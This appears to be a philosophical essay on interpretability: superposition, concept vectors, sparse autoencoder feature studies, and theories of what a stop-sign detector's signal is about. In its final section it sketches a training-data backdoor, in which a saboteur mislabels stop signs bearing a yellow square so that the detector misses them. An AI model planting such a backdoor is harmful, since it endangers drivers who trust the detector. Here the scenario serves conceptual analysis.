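If the next layer sets negative readings to zero, every picture that shows just one of the three is read correctly. When two appear together, each of their readings drops to half the correct strength, and when all three appear, the readings cancel out. The arrangement therefore works only for things that seldom occur together. If each were present in 1 picture in 100, independently of the others, two or more would appear together in only about 3 pictures in 10,000.

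Both units in the example are polysemantic, since unit 1 is positive for stop signs and pedestrians, and unit 2 is positive for stop signs and traffic lights. A value of 0.26 on unit 1 could come from a pedestrian or a faint stop sign, and only the values of both units together show which. Grindrod reports that Elhage and colleagues, who studied superposition at the AI company Anthropic in 2022, thought of such a network as simulating a larger one in which every feature has its own unit.

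### Building a direction from examples

Testing with concept activation vectors, or TCAV, is a way of finding the direction for a concept that the researcher has chosen in advance. Kim and colleagues introduced it in 2018. As Freiesleben describes it, the method starts from a trained image classifier and goes through these steps:

1. Collect some photographs that show the concept and some that do not.
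2. Run them all through the classifier and record the activations in one layer.
3. Fit a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that separates the two groups of photographs using a weighted sum of the activations.
4. Take the weights as the concept's direction v. Geometrically, v stands at right angles to the boundary between the groups.
5. Add a small multiple of v to the activations for other photographs, or subtract it, and see how the classifier's predictions change.

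If h stands for everything the network does between the chosen layer and the stop-sign score, the last step measures

h(a + εv) − h(a)

where ε is a small number. A positive result means that a little more of the concept raises the stop-sign score.

TCAV's third step tests for coactivation and its fifth for a functional role, which are Freiesleben's two conditions. The fifth step is needed because a regression can find information that the network never uses. Sawant and Krejčí (2026) make this point in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* about all simple classifiers fitted to a network's activations.

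Kim and colleagues found that one classifier relied on colours such as red and yellow to recognise fire engines, and that another associated aprons with women. Freiesleben counts such results as evidence that networks learn some human concepts.

However, the direction depends on the photographs used to find it. In Freiesleben's example, basketballs are the only orange objects in the collection. The regression could then separate the groups equally well by colour, so the "basketball" direction might really be an "orange" direction. Similarly, a direction that separates photographs of stop signs from photographs of empty roads might stand for red, octagons, or junctions, where stop signs usually are.

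The fifth step does not expose this mistake. If the classifier uses redness to recognise stop signs, adding redness will raise the stop-sign score just as adding "stop sign" would. As with single units, the scores for other red signs give a better test. Researchers can also put red octagons, other red signs and junctions without stop signs into the second group of photographs. Each control rules out one rival explanation, but only if somebody thinks of it, and nobody will know which photographs to add if the network relies on a pixel pattern that people have no word for.

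### Learning the directions from the activations

A sparse autoencoder does not need a list of concepts. It is a small auxiliary network that researchers train on the activations of a layer while leaving the original network unchanged. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give its standard form, which in simplified notation is

f = σ(Ex + b)

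x̂ = Df + c

Here x is the list of activations in the layer, and f is a much longer list, with one number for each learned feature. E and D are tables of weights, b and c are constants, and σ turns negative values into zero. Each column of D is the direction for one feature. The autoencoder breaks x down into features, then adds their directions together, each scaled by the feature's activity, to produce a reconstruction x̂.

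Training adjusts all these weights to reduce a loss with two main parts:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second penalises the total activity of the m features, with strength λ. The penalty makes training favour solutions in which only a few features are active at a time; without it, the autoencoder could copy its input. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the k most active features.

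In the two-unit example, a stop sign produces the activations (0.71, 0.71). An autoencoder with one feature for each unit could rebuild these activations exactly, with a penalty of about 1.4λ. An autoencoder with a feature in the stop-sign direction could rebuild them exactly using only that feature, with a penalty of λ. The penalty therefore pushes the autoencoder towards the stop-sign direction if stop signs are common enough in the training pictures.

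Large autoencoders have too many features for people to inspect, so a language model usually writes the labels. It reads passages on which a feature was active and describes what they have in common. It then uses that description to predict how active the feature will be on other passages, and the correlation between predicted and actual activity is the feature's interpretability score. The label is based only on what activates the feature, not on how the feature affects the output. Researchers test that effect by steering, which means artificially raising or lowering the feature's activity while the model being studied runs and checking whether the output changes as the label suggests.

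The most famous demonstration is in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), for which Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers forced it to be highly active, the model's output was only about the bridge and even described the model as the bridge. Grindrod, who recounts the case, adds that researchers usually have to make a feature more active than it ever becomes by itself to get a noticeable effect, and that steering often reduces a model's output to nonsense. Steering at such strengths is therefore better evidence of how a direction can affect the output than of how it ordinarily does.

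### Do the features match their labels?

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tested such features against Freiesleben's two conditions. They used publicly available autoencoders for Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion parameters. Each of the model's 32 layers had its own autoencoder with 32,768 features.

Some features did well. One in layer 18, labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms", was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese, and its activity increased as sentences became more closely related to coffee. The unmodified model continued "My favorite drink is" with a margarita, but it wrote about coffee when the researchers raised the feature's activity. When they lowered it and gave the model a sentence about a part of a Swedish breakfast that grows mainly in Brazil, the model answered "100% natural" instead of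 "100% Arabica coffee".

A feature in layer 29 was labelled "references to coffee" but was active on the letters "coff", including those in "coffin". Reducing its activation made the model write "casket" instead of "coffin" when continuing a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral. Another feature, labelled "Morocco", responded to "mor", as in "morsel" and "morals".

Ronge and colleagues conclude that these features represent strings of letters, not human concepts. Yet the layer 29 feature arguably meets both of Freiesleben's conditions, since it is active when the string "coff" occurs, and suppressing it removes words that contain the string. The feature is mislabeled, but testing Freiesleben's conditions can show this only if someone tries "coffin" as well as "coffee". A stop-sign feature might likewise detect the letters "STOP", and nobody would notice without testing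 it on something like a shop window with the words "STOP SMOKING".

Other results are harder to blame on a poor label:

- **Overlapping features.** Layer 18 had five features with coffee in their labels. For each label the researchers chose ten fitting words, such as "WiFi" for café culture. On only two of the five lists was the intended feature the most active one.
- **Dependence on context.** A feature labelled as responding to drinks, "particularly wine and coffee", was silent on the word "coffee" by itself but active after "cup of", even in "cup of poison".
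- **Constant activity.** A feature labelled as responding to climate change was active on more than 96% of tokens, the words and word fragments into which the model divides a text.
- **Erratic steering.** With a tennis feature slightly raised, the model's favourite sport changed from baseball to soccer. It took twice the strength to get tennis.

Ronge and colleagues picked their examples by hand. The failures are real, but the study gives no estimate of how common they are.

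### How often a feature misses

*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) measures one kind of failure, in which a feature does not respond to texts like the ones that activate it. For each feature, the researchers gave a language model 15 excerpts that had activated it and had the model write ten new texts of the same kind. The feature's sensitivity is the share of new texts that activate it. They gave the model no label for the feature, so a bad label could not distort the result.

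They applied the method to an autoencoder with about a million features, trained on the language model Gemma 2 2B. Most features did well. But of 1,347 features with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (about 6%) responded to no more than half of the new texts, including 23 that responded to no more than a fifth. Poor-quality texts do not explain these failures. Human judges who did not know where each text came from rated 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of the texts that had activated it.

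Sensitivity is close to the hit rate in the studies of image classifiers, but it doesn't account for false alarms, so the climate-change feature in Llama 3.1, which is active on nearly everything, would score almost perfectly. The 6% figure also covers only fairly common features. Tian and colleagues began with 10,000 features and kept 2,061, excluding those that were too rare or that stopped activating when the excerpts were shortened. In a varied collection of pictures, a stop-sign feature might well be among the rare ones.

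Larger autoencoders had lower average sensitivity, between 0.85 and 0.87 with a million features compared with 0.92 to 0.94 with about 65,000. One known cause of low sensitivity is absorption. When a feature for algebra is active, a more general feature for mathematics can fail to activate, because the penalty is lower for one active feature than for two. Similarly, an autoencoder for a traffic-sign classifier might learn a "road sign" feature that responds to every sign except stop signs. Its most active examples would all be road signs, so they wouldn't show that it misses stop signs.

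### Do the features belong to the network or to the autoencoder?

If sparse autoencoders uncovered the true components of a network, their results should not depend on arbitrary choices such as the number of features. Leask and colleagues call a set of features canonical if it is unique and complete, and its features cannot be divided further. They tested sparse autoencoders on two language models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, and concluded that the method does not find such a set.

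One test of completeness is to move features from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the added feature carried information that the smaller one lacked. In one autoencoder with 1,536 features, 657 had no close counterpart in another autoencoder half its size, including a feature for the phrase "make sure". Smaller autoencoders therefore miss some things altogether rather than just describing them more coarsely.

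To test whether features can be divided, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of the first. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein down into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words beginning with a capital E. They attribute such compound features to the training penalty on active features. A small autoencoder can describe a blue square with one feature for "blue" and one for "square". A larger one has room for a single "blue square" feature, which incurs a smaller penalty because only one feature has to be active. But the second autoencoder accounted for only about 55% of the variation in the directions, so the Einstein feature may contain something that its parts leave out.

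A small autoencoder might likewise describe a stop sign with separate features for red, octagons and white letters, and a larger one with a single feature for all three together. Whether the traffic-sign network "has a stop-sign feature" would then depend on the autoencoder size the researcher chose, even though the network's weights and outputs would be the same either way.

Even with the number of features fixed, an autoencoder can learn different features if training starts from different random weights, which are set by a seed. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, changing only the seed. They counted two features from different runs as the same if the cosine of the angle between their directions was at least 0.7, an angle of at most about 45 degrees. That is a close match in a space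 with hundreds of dimensions, where the angle between unrelated directions is almost always close to 90 degrees.

In the main set-up, which kept the 64 most active features, about 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. The stable features accounted for most of the autoencoder's ability to reconstruct the activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable ones more often responded to superficial things such as punctuation and fragments of words. An autoencoder with the penalty in the loss above, and about as many active features, had 81% stable features and only 0.3% unstable ones, but it captured 83% of the variation in the activations instead of 89%.

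As a group, the unstable features covered roughly the same region of the space in every run, even though the individual directions differed, so they were not just noise. Similarly, one person can give positions on a map by north and east, and another by north-east and north-west, and both describe the same territory. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data in which they knew the true directions. They placed 20 of the 100 features in a single plane. Different runs almost always recovered the other 80, but a feature in the plane had only about a 25% chance of reappearing in another run. The researchers do not claim that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

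They also trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. The features could still get automatic labels with high scores, but hardly any were stable across seeds. A convincing label is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned the concept, and checking whether the feature recurs across seeds is a useful further test.

The seed matters more in some networks than in others. *PhysSAE* (2026) examines networks trained to solve physics equations. Features from different runs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.35, even when they were paired to maximize similarity.

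Researchers have also used sparse autoencoders on image models, including InceptionV1, where one found the combinations of units that fill gaps among the curve detectors. According to Gerasimov and colleagues, Fel and colleagues proposed in 2025 to reduce the instability of the features learned from large vision models by tying them to typical points in the data. The detailed tests on Llama, Gemma and GPT-2 all concern text, so their percentages may not carry over to images, but researchers could run the same tests on an image model. They could train autoencoders of several sizes, with several seeds each, on one layer of a traffic-sign classifier. There would be much better reason to attribute a stop-sign direction to the classifier if it kept turning up than if it appeared only once. Researchers could also directly measure the direction's effect on the stop-sign score, and that effect does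 not depend on which autoencoder suggested the direction.

### Does any part have a content of its own?

Even if a direction recurred in every run and strongly affected the stop-sign score, people could still disagree about whether it represents stop signs. In *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, Duede (2023) argues that researchers generally have no good reason to believe that units, groups of units or weights represent particular aspects of the world. Duede distinguishes two senses of "represent". In the functional sense, an internal state represents something if it has identifiable effects on behaviour or helps to achieve a goal. The relational sense requires it to correspond to something outside the network. Duede accepts that networks have internal representations in the functional sense and that their inputs and outputs represent things in the relational sense. Duede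 considers it unjustified to believe that the parts in between also represent things in the relational sense, but does not claim that this belief is false.

People often hold that belief because networks seem to build complex concepts out of simple ones, layer by layer. Duede discusses a network that predicts a property of chemical compounds. Its first layer appeared to group the elements as the periodic table does, and later layers appeared to respond to interactions between elements, so its makers concluded that it had learned some chemistry. Duede objects that this assumes what it should prove. A network combines functions, since each layer computes its numbers from those of the layer before, but that doesn't show that it combines meanings. At most, each layer represents the previous layer, much as a photograph of a painting of an orchard is a picture of the painting, not the orchard.

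Another reason is that the contents may be there but spread over many units, as in distributed coding. Duede answers that if every unit helps to represent everything, changing any one weight alters what all the units contribute. Adding one training photograph, or just training again, would be enough to change these contributions, which makes them poor candidates for a fixed meaning.

This second argument is less convincing for networks that distribute processing less evenly across their units. The ablations by Bau and colleagues showed that their classifier's recognition of a given scene depended mostly on a small group of units, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that every unit takes part in everything. But Duede can reply that ablation reveals a functional role, which was never in dispute. The stable features in GPT-2 don't answer the objection either, because Gerasimov and colleagues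 retrained only the autoencoders, not GPT-2 itself. To answer it, researchers would have to retrain the network and find the same features.

Grindrod holds instead that features can have content, but not by themselves. The paper defends holism about language models, the view that a word's meaning depends on its relations to other words. Sparse autoencoders seem to threaten this view, because if the activations for "king" are a sum of features such as "royal" and "masculine", the meaning of "king" may simply be made of those parts.

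Grindrod answers that features can add up to a network's activations without being components of meaning. By analogy, if we printed every English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten columns, many of the strips would be identical. We could rebuild many words from a shared stock of strips, but no strip would be part of a word's meaning.

The analogy is limited because many features are interpretable and paper strips are not, as Grindrod partly concedes. Strips also have no counterpart to steering. But few of the actual features Grindrod looks at seem to be basic building blocks. For the word "growing" in a sentence from *Moby-Dick*, only four features of a small language model made a noticeable contribution, and the strongest was a feature for "grow" and "grown". A random sample from Gemma 2 2B included features for salt, roofing materials and air conditioning. A feature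 for "grow" does not explain how the network represents growing, because it has the same content, and a stop-sign feature would have the same problem.

Grindrod therefore treats features, like words, as items in the network of meanings. Two models represent the same meaning to the extent that a word has the same nearest neighbours in both, even if the models differ in size and share no directions. This suggests an answer to Duede's point about retraining. After a second training run, the stop-sign direction might involve entirely different units, but if its nearest neighbours were still the directions for "no entry" and "give way", a holist could say that its content had stayed the same.

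However, a direction's similarity to other directions does not connect any of them to actual signs. Philosophers call this worry the grounding problem, and Grindrod mentions it in connection with language models, whose initial training uses only text. A traffic-sign classifier differs because its activations depend, through a camera, on the signs themselves.

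## What makes the detector's signal about stop signs?

StopSignDetector is causally connected to real stop signs through its camera. On the simplest theories of content, this kind of connection makes one thing be about another. The standard example is smoke, which carries information about fire whether or not anyone sees it.

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein 2024) explains that philosophers disagree about how closely a state must correlate with stop signs to carry information about them. Under Fred Dretske's strict 1981 standard, a state carries the information that a stop sign is present only if, given the state and certain background conditions, the probability of a stop sign is 1. Others require only that the state make a stop sign more probable. If StopSignDetector blinked even once at a plastic replica, it would fail the strict standard, unless the background conditions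 exclude replicas.

Stop signs easily meet the weaker standard, but so do too many other candidates for what the signal is about. A blink also makes it more probable that there is a red octagon ahead, that the car is near a junction, and that a certain pattern of light has reached the camera. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty with cells in the visual cortex that respond to a bright patch next to a dark one. Judged only by the information it carries, such a cell could represent an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects or a bit of texture.

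Baker and colleagues add that information alone cannot explain error. Someone who puts on prism glasses that flip the image will reach to the left for a cup on the right. The natural explanation is that the visual system misrepresents where the cup is. Yet the visual states still depend on the cup's position as closely as before, so they carry just as much information about it.

### The disjunction problem

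Jerry Fodor turned this worry about error into a general challenge in 1987. Landau and Keren (2026) retell it in *The Concept of Representation in ML* using dogs and a horse. Dogs cause a certain state in someone's brain, and one dark evening a horse causes it too. If a state represents whatever causes it, this one represents "dog or horse", so the person made no mistake about the horse. Fodor called this the disjunction problem because the state's content becomes a list of alternatives joined by "or".

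StopSignDetector has the same problem with the photograph of a stop sign on a billboard, since the blink might mean "stop sign or picture of one". We could eliminate every error by adding its cause to what the blink means, but then the blink could never be wrong, and a driver couldn't learn anything about the road from it.

Dretske's solution, as Goldstein and Levinstein describe it, was to count only the information a state carries by the end of a learning period. StopSignDetector's training is a clearly defined learning period. If the training collection had only real signs under the label "stop sign", the blink came to be about real signs, and blinking at the billboard is an error. But the network would also have blinked at a billboard during training if the collection had included one. It seems arbitrary for the blink's content to depend on which pictures were left out of the collection.

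Dennis Stampe proposed in 1977 to count only the causes that operate under optimal conditions. This excludes the horse in the dark and anything that triggers a blink because of fog or a dirty lens, but not the billboard, which triggers a blink in perfect light.

Fodor's own answer, which he called asymmetric dependence, was that the wrong causes depend on the right one but not the reverse. Goldstein and Levinstein give the example of a mule painted to look like a zebra. The mule makes people think "zebra" only because zebras do, but zebras would have that effect even if nobody ever painted a mule. Fodor's answer seems to give the right result for the billboard. If StopSignDetector stopped responding to the look of real signs, it would also stop responding to pictures of them, but a distance sensor could make it ignore flat pictures without affecting its response to real signs.

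However, the same reasoning favours property S, the unknown structural property the network responds to, over stop signs. The network blinks at stop signs only because they have property S. If the authorities repainted every stop sign blue, the network might no longer blink at them but would still blink at anything with property S. Fodor's test therefore rules out the billboard as part of the signal's content, but the content it selects may be a property nobody has a word for.

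Another way to narrow the choice is to look at how the system uses the internal state. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a language model that Li and colleagues trained in 2022 on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without showing it a board or explaining the rules. A simple classifier could read the state of each square from the model's activations with an error rate of 1.7%. When the researchers altered the activations for a square, the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board, which shows that the model uses the information. But similar evidence about a stop-sign unit wouldn't settle what its activity represents, because the car might use that activity to find stop signs, red octagons or junctions. To choose among these, we would need to know what the car uses the activity for.

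### What training selected for

Teleosemantic theories tie content to functions of the kind that biologists attribute to organs. A heart pumps blood and makes a noise, but only the pumping is its function. An organ can have a function that it fails to perform. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of a damaged pineal gland, which still has the function of secreting melatonin even if it can't secrete any. Similarly, if the blink has the function of indicating stop signs, a blink at a billboard is a failure to perform that function, so the content doesn't have to include billboards.

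Most supporters of these theories hold that a thing's function is what it or earlier things of its type were selected for. If the aim is to explain how content arises from things that have none, this selection cannot depend on anyone's intentions, including those of StopSignDetector's makers, because intentions already have content. But the selection need not be biological evolution. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists proposals that functions can also come from learning, conditioning, or any process that keeps some variants and discards others.

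Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training a network is such a process, since weights that reduce the loss tend to persist. They acknowledge that mutations in nature are random, whereas a training program adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the loss, but they don't think this difference matters, because either process gives a clear sense of a goal and of failing to reach it. They write about language models, but the traffic-sign classifier learned in the same way.

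It is harder to say what the process selected for. Nearly all the photographs labelled "stop sign" also showed red octagons, so the process would have kept weights that respond to the look of a red octagon for the same reason as weights that respond to stop signs.

### The frog and the fly

Teleosemanticists have argued about this difficulty for decades using the example of the frog, whose visual system Jerome Lettvin and colleagues described in a famous 1959 study. A frog snaps its tongue at small things that cross its field of vision, and in a pond these are often flies. The candidates for what its brain represents include a bug, frog food, and a small dark moving thing. Fodor objected in 1990 that natural selection doesn't determine which of these the brain represents, because the small dark moving things around frogs were mostly food, and a frog that tracked either would have eaten equally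 well. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* lists more than a dozen attempts to answer the objection and reports a consensus that none of them is convincing.

Ruth Millikan's answer starts from the mechanisms that use the state, here the ones that control the frog's tongue and stomach. Snapping helped the frog's ancestors survive only when it brought in food, so on her theory the state represents frog food.

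Karen Neander starts from what triggers the state and relies on detailed research on toads, which Egan summarises in *The Elusive Role of Normal-Proper Function in Cognitive Science*. Toads turn towards things that look like worms, meaning things of constant width that move in the direction of their length. T5-2 cells, a class of cells in the midbrain, directly produce this turn. They respond to the wormlike look and movement, and stay inactive when prey lacks these features. Neander concludes that the cells represent a moving wormlike thing, which is close to "small dark moving thing". Egan thinks this should end the dispute among teleosemanticists, although Egan rejects teleosemantics itself.

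For StopSignDetector, Millikan's approach favours "stop sign", because stopping the car serves its purpose only where there is a stop sign. Neander's approach favours a visible pattern, such as a red octagon with white marks, or property S. Responding to the billboard is therefore an error on Millikan's approach and a correct detection on Neander's. The two approaches also disagree about a real stop sign under thick snow, which leaves the detector's light off. The unlit light is wrong if it means that there is no stop sign ahead, but right if it means that the pattern is absent.

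Neander's approach fits the training of StopSignDetector better than Millikan's does. In frogs, the cells that control the tongue evolved alongside the tongue and stomach, so catching food shaped those cells. No car or brake took part in training StopSignDetector. Training used its scores only to calculate the loss, which would have been the same if the classifier had been intended for sorting holiday photographs. Millikan could include a longer history in which engineers kept the versions that stopped cars in the right places, but this brings in the engineers' intentions.

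What the blink could mean also depends on the details of Neander's theory. In *Seeing Past Causes*, Collier contrasts Neander's 2017 version, on which a state has the content F if its function is to be caused by F, with a version on which its function is to vary together with F. Stop signs usually stand at junctions, so blinks vary together with junctions. But if the network responds only to the sign, junctions don't cause blinks. The blink could therefore mean "junction ahead" on the second version, but not on Neander's.

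### Functions from feedback

In Nicholas Shea's theory, published in 2018, functions can come from learning and design as well as from evolution, provided that internal states help guide the system's behaviour and feedback stabilises the behaviour that succeeds. Landau and Keren recommend the theory for thinking about AI systems because it does not require an evolutionary history. In Shea's theory, what a state represents depends partly on the later parts of the system that use it.

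StopSignDetector was trained to match labels, and tracking stop signs can be a way to do that, since the labellers were looking at photographs of signs. The blink therefore need not represent what a labeller would call a stop sign. Goldstein and Levinstein make a similar argument about language models, whose initial training rewards only predicting the next word. They argue that tracking the world can be an efficient way to predict words.

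Feedback could also continue after training. If the manufacturer collects reports of cars that drove past stop signs and retrains the network on them, the network's responses persist partly because they make cars stop in the right places. Shea's theory then gives a much better reason to say the signal is about stop signs than it does for a network that has only matched labels. It also implies that two copies of the network could slowly diverge in content if one manufacturer retrains its copy on reports from the road and the other doesn't.

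### Anchoring

*Making AI Intelligible* takes its main theory from Saul Kripke's account of names, which is a form of externalism. Someone gives a baby a name, and others learn it from those who were there and pass it on. A speaker at the end of this chain refers to that person because of the chain, even if everything the speaker believes about the person is false. Kripke extended the idea to words for kinds of things, such as "gold", which people can introduce using samples.

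Cappelen and Dever apply this picture to SmartCredit, an imagined program that classifies loan applicants. They ask what makes its output "high risk" about being a high risk. A Kripkean would look to the program's history, but Mścisławski notes that it is unclear what would count as the naming event, what would pass the reference on, and whether an AI system can be a link in such a chain. People who pick up a name normally intend to use it as others do, but SmartCredit may have no intentions.

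They respond by removing the features that only human speakers have, and call the result de-anthropocentrised externalism. They replace the naming event with AI anchoring, in which people label a set of training cases by hand, a scoring function measures how well the system's outputs match the labels, and training changes the system to improve the score. For StopSignDetector, the labelled photographs serve as Kripke's samples, and training ties the blink to them. On this account, the perverse programmer's announcement about giraffes doesn't change what the blink is about, because it comes after training and has no effect on the labels or the weights.

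Anchoring still leaves open what the blink is tied to. On the **shared-property theory**, it is about the property that the cases labelled "stop sign" have in common. On the **intended-property theory**, it is about the property that the labeller meant to pick out. The shared-property theory does not depend on the labeller's thoughts, but it faces the disjunction problem again because the photographs have many properties in common. The intended-property theory gives the answer "stop sign", but it borrows that content from a human mind, so it cannot explain how content arises in the first place. Borrowed content may be enough for a device that people built to warn drivers, and printed words have their meaning in much the same way.

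### How the scoring function could matter

Cappelen and Dever also consider whether the choice of scoring function could affect content. Two common choices are the Brier score and log-loss. If p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label for a photograph, they are

Brier score = (1 − p)²

log-loss = −ln p

Lower is better for both the Brier score and log-loss. The Brier score for one photograph is at most 1, but log-loss grows without limit as p approaches 0, so it penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily.

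Suppose training could produce either of two networks, and we test both on 100 photographs. One responds to red octagons. Its confidence is always near 100%, but it misclassifies three snow-covered stop signs. The other responds to a mixture of poles, junctions and patches of red. It classifies every photograph correctly, but never with high confidence.

| Network responds to | Probability given to the correct label | Total Brier score | Total log-loss |
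|---|---|---|---|
| Red octagons | 0.999 for 97 photographs, 0.001 for 3 | 2.99 | 20.8 |
| Poles, junctions and red patches | 0.82 for all 100 | 3.24 | 19.8 |

Training with the Brier score would favour the first network, and training with log-loss would favour the second. If the blink is about whatever property does best under the scoring function, then two companies with the same photographs and labels but different scoring functions could end up with blinks that mean different things, without their customers knowing.

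The two scores lead to different answers only when no available network fits all the photographs. Both reward a network for giving accurate probabilities, so a sufficiently flexible network with enough data would give much the same answers under either. On the intended-property theory, the scoring function affects only how well the network detects stop signs, not what its blink is about.

### A rule for choosing between theories

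Cappelen and Dever propose choosing between such theories of content by preferring the one that maximises the interpreter's knowledge. Mścisławski emphasises that this knowledge belongs to the system's users, not to the system itself, whose training may amount to minimising a function. For example, an applicant whom SmartCredit rejects wants to know whether she is likely to miss her payments.

For StopSignDetector, the rule favours the intended-property theory. On ordinary roads, a driver who takes the blink to mean "stop sign" will usually learn that there is a stop sign ahead. If the blink were about property S, the driver could learn at most that property S is present, which is useless to someone who has never heard of that property.

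The rule applies to whole theories, which keeps us from choosing the content of each blink separately. If we could do that, we could say that the blink at a red tabletop meant "red tabletop", and the system would never be wrong. But under a theory that allowed this, drivers couldn't tell what any particular blink meant, so they would learn less from it.

But the rule makes what an output is about depend on the interpreter's aims. An engineer investigating why the network fails in snow might learn more from a theory on which the blink is about property S. Mścisławski reports that Cappelen and Dever accept a result of this kind in their discussion of names.

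### Objections to anchoring

Mścisławski observes that for a system trained on labelled cases, correctness ultimately depends on what its human trainers believe to be true. This is a serious problem for a theory on which the labels set the standard, because then the labellers as a group could never be wrong. The intended-property theory can avoid this problem because labellers intend to mark stop signs, and whether a photograph shows one depends on the sign, so their labels can be wrong by their own standard.

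He also complains that the book moves from theory to theory without enough justification. It uses a Kripkean theory for the predicate "high risk" and a mental-files theory for names, in which a system refers to an applicant by collecting information about that person through a suitable relation. It uses a teleofunctional theory for predication, which is what makes an output apply "high risk" to the applicant instead of just listing the two. On this theory, an act counts as predication because of its role in producing judgements that guide action. Mścisławski adds that Cappelen and Dever do not say whether a theory that fails for AI has failed definitively or needs more research.

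One can reply with the knowledge rule, since there is no reason to expect a single theory to maximise knowledge about names, predicates and judgements alike. But the rule itself needs defending, because it is not obvious why the meaning of a blink should depend on what would be informative for drivers. We would not decide what a fossil is evidence of by asking which answer would teach us the most. A defender could say that people make signals to pass on knowledge, whereas nobody makes fossils. That defence works well for StopSignDetector's light but less well for an inner unit, which nobody designed as a signal.

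Cappelen and Dever (2024) also raise a more radical doubt. In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, they argue that AI systems may differ from us both in what their states represent and in what makes those states represent anything. If the differences are large enough, a single theory of content may not cover both them and us. Anchoring was adapted from a theory of human names by removing the parts specific to humans, so it could be the wrong starting point. The doubt is less serious for a road-sign classifier, whose labels and purpose come from people, than for a system that develops signals nobody planned.

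### Content as the interpreter's gloss

Egan rejects the assumption that a system's history gives it standards of correctness. When scientists explain vision or movement computationally, they say which mathematical function a system computes, and they don't need to know how the system evolved. Egan's example is a device that adds. We interpret one of its states as 57, another as 43, and a third as 100. If the device goes from the first two to the third, it has added correctly. If it goes to a state we interpret as 99, it has made a mistake, and if it goes to a state with no interpretation, it has broken down. We need only the interpretation and the function to make these judgments.

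Computing a function helps a creature with a task such as seeing only in suitable surroundings. Egan cites Shimon Ullman's hypothesis that the visual system recovers the shape of a moving object from three views of four points. The calculation works because most objects in our world are rigid. In other work, Egan calls the everyday content of a system's internal states, such as "edge" or "prey", a gloss, meaning a description that connects the calculation to the task that interests us.

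On this view, StopSignDetector literally computes a function from 3,072 pixel values to a set of scores. It computes this function correctly for both the billboard and a real sign, and would miscalculate only if something like a memory chip were faulty. "Stop sign" is our gloss on one of the scores, and it is a good gloss because, on our roads, a high stop-sign score usually goes with a stop sign. The detector's response to the billboard is an error relative to that gloss.

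This account explains why researchers can agree on everything a unit does and still disagree about its label. It does less well at explaining how a label can be wrong. If we chose the gloss "giraffe", the calculation would not change. Egan can reply that this would be a bad gloss, because computing these scores doesn't help anyone find giraffes. So surroundings and usefulness limit which glosses are reasonable, but several may be reasonable at once, including "stop sign" and "red octagon".

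### A few wrong labels

Suppose that 1,000 training photographs have the label "stop sign", but five of them show no-entry signs. Cappelen and Dever imagine a labeller called Pat who makes mistakes of this general kind. After training, the network may either treat the five as noise and not blink at no-entry signs, or memorise them and blink at those five pictures.

If the detector treats the wrong labels as noise, few theories have any difficulty. On informational theories and on Fodor's, labels matter only through the responses they produce, which are unchanged. The shared-property theory needs a small revision, because not all 1,000 cases are stop signs. Kripke allowed for this in his discussion of gold. If a few of the samples turn out to be something else, the word still refers to the substance that makes up almost all of them. But "almost all" is vague, and with 300 wrong labels it would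 be hard to say whether the signal was about stop signs or about red signs in general.

On the intended-property theory, the reason for the mistakes matters, but their proportion doesn't. If Pat's finger slipped, or Pat misjudged a blurry photograph, the intended property is still being a stop sign. If Pat thinks "stop sign" means any red sign, the blink might be about red signs. Many externalists would disagree about this last case. Tyler Burge argued in 1979 that people who misunderstand a word can still mean what their community means by it, as long as they defer to others about its use.

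If the network memorises the five pictures, the verdicts differ more. Training kept certain weights because they raised the stop-sign score for those five no-entry signs. If functions come only from training, blinking at those pictures is part of what the network was selected to do, so it is hard to call it an error on either Neander's theory or Shea's. Feedback from real roads would give Shea grounds for calling it an error, and the purpose of braking would give Millikan grounds. Egan would say that the network computes its function correctly and that the five blinks are errors only under the gloss "stop sign".

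### A network trained to miss marked signs

Now suppose a saboteur adds photographs to the training data of stop signs with a small yellow square on them, all labelled "speed limit". After training, the light blinks at ordinary stop signs but stays dark for any sign with the square. Security researchers call this a backdoor. The network does what its training rewarded, yet a driver who goes through a junction because the light stayed dark would say the detector was wrong.

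| Theory | What the blink is about | Is the dark light at a marked sign an error? |
|---|---|---|
| Informational | Stop signs, unmarked stop signs and whatever else goes with a blink | No clear standard of error |
| Fodor | Probably the look of an unmarked stop sign | No |
| Millikan | Stop signs, if the car's braking fixes the function | Yes |
| Neander | The look of an unmarked stop sign | No |
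| Shea | Unmarked stop signs after training, but feedback from the road could change this | Not at first |
| Shared-property anchoring | Unmarked stop signs | No |
| Intended-property anchoring | Depends on whose intention counts | Yes, if it is the manufacturer's |
| Egan | Whatever the interpreter's gloss says | Yes for a driver who uses the gloss "stop sign" |

The saboteur's intention supports two interpretations of the signal. The saboteur meant to give the label "stop sign" only to unmarked signs, which suggests that the signal is about unmarked stop signs. But the saboteur also wanted the system to miss signs that are really there, and this plan makes sense only if the signal is supposed to be about stop signs in general.

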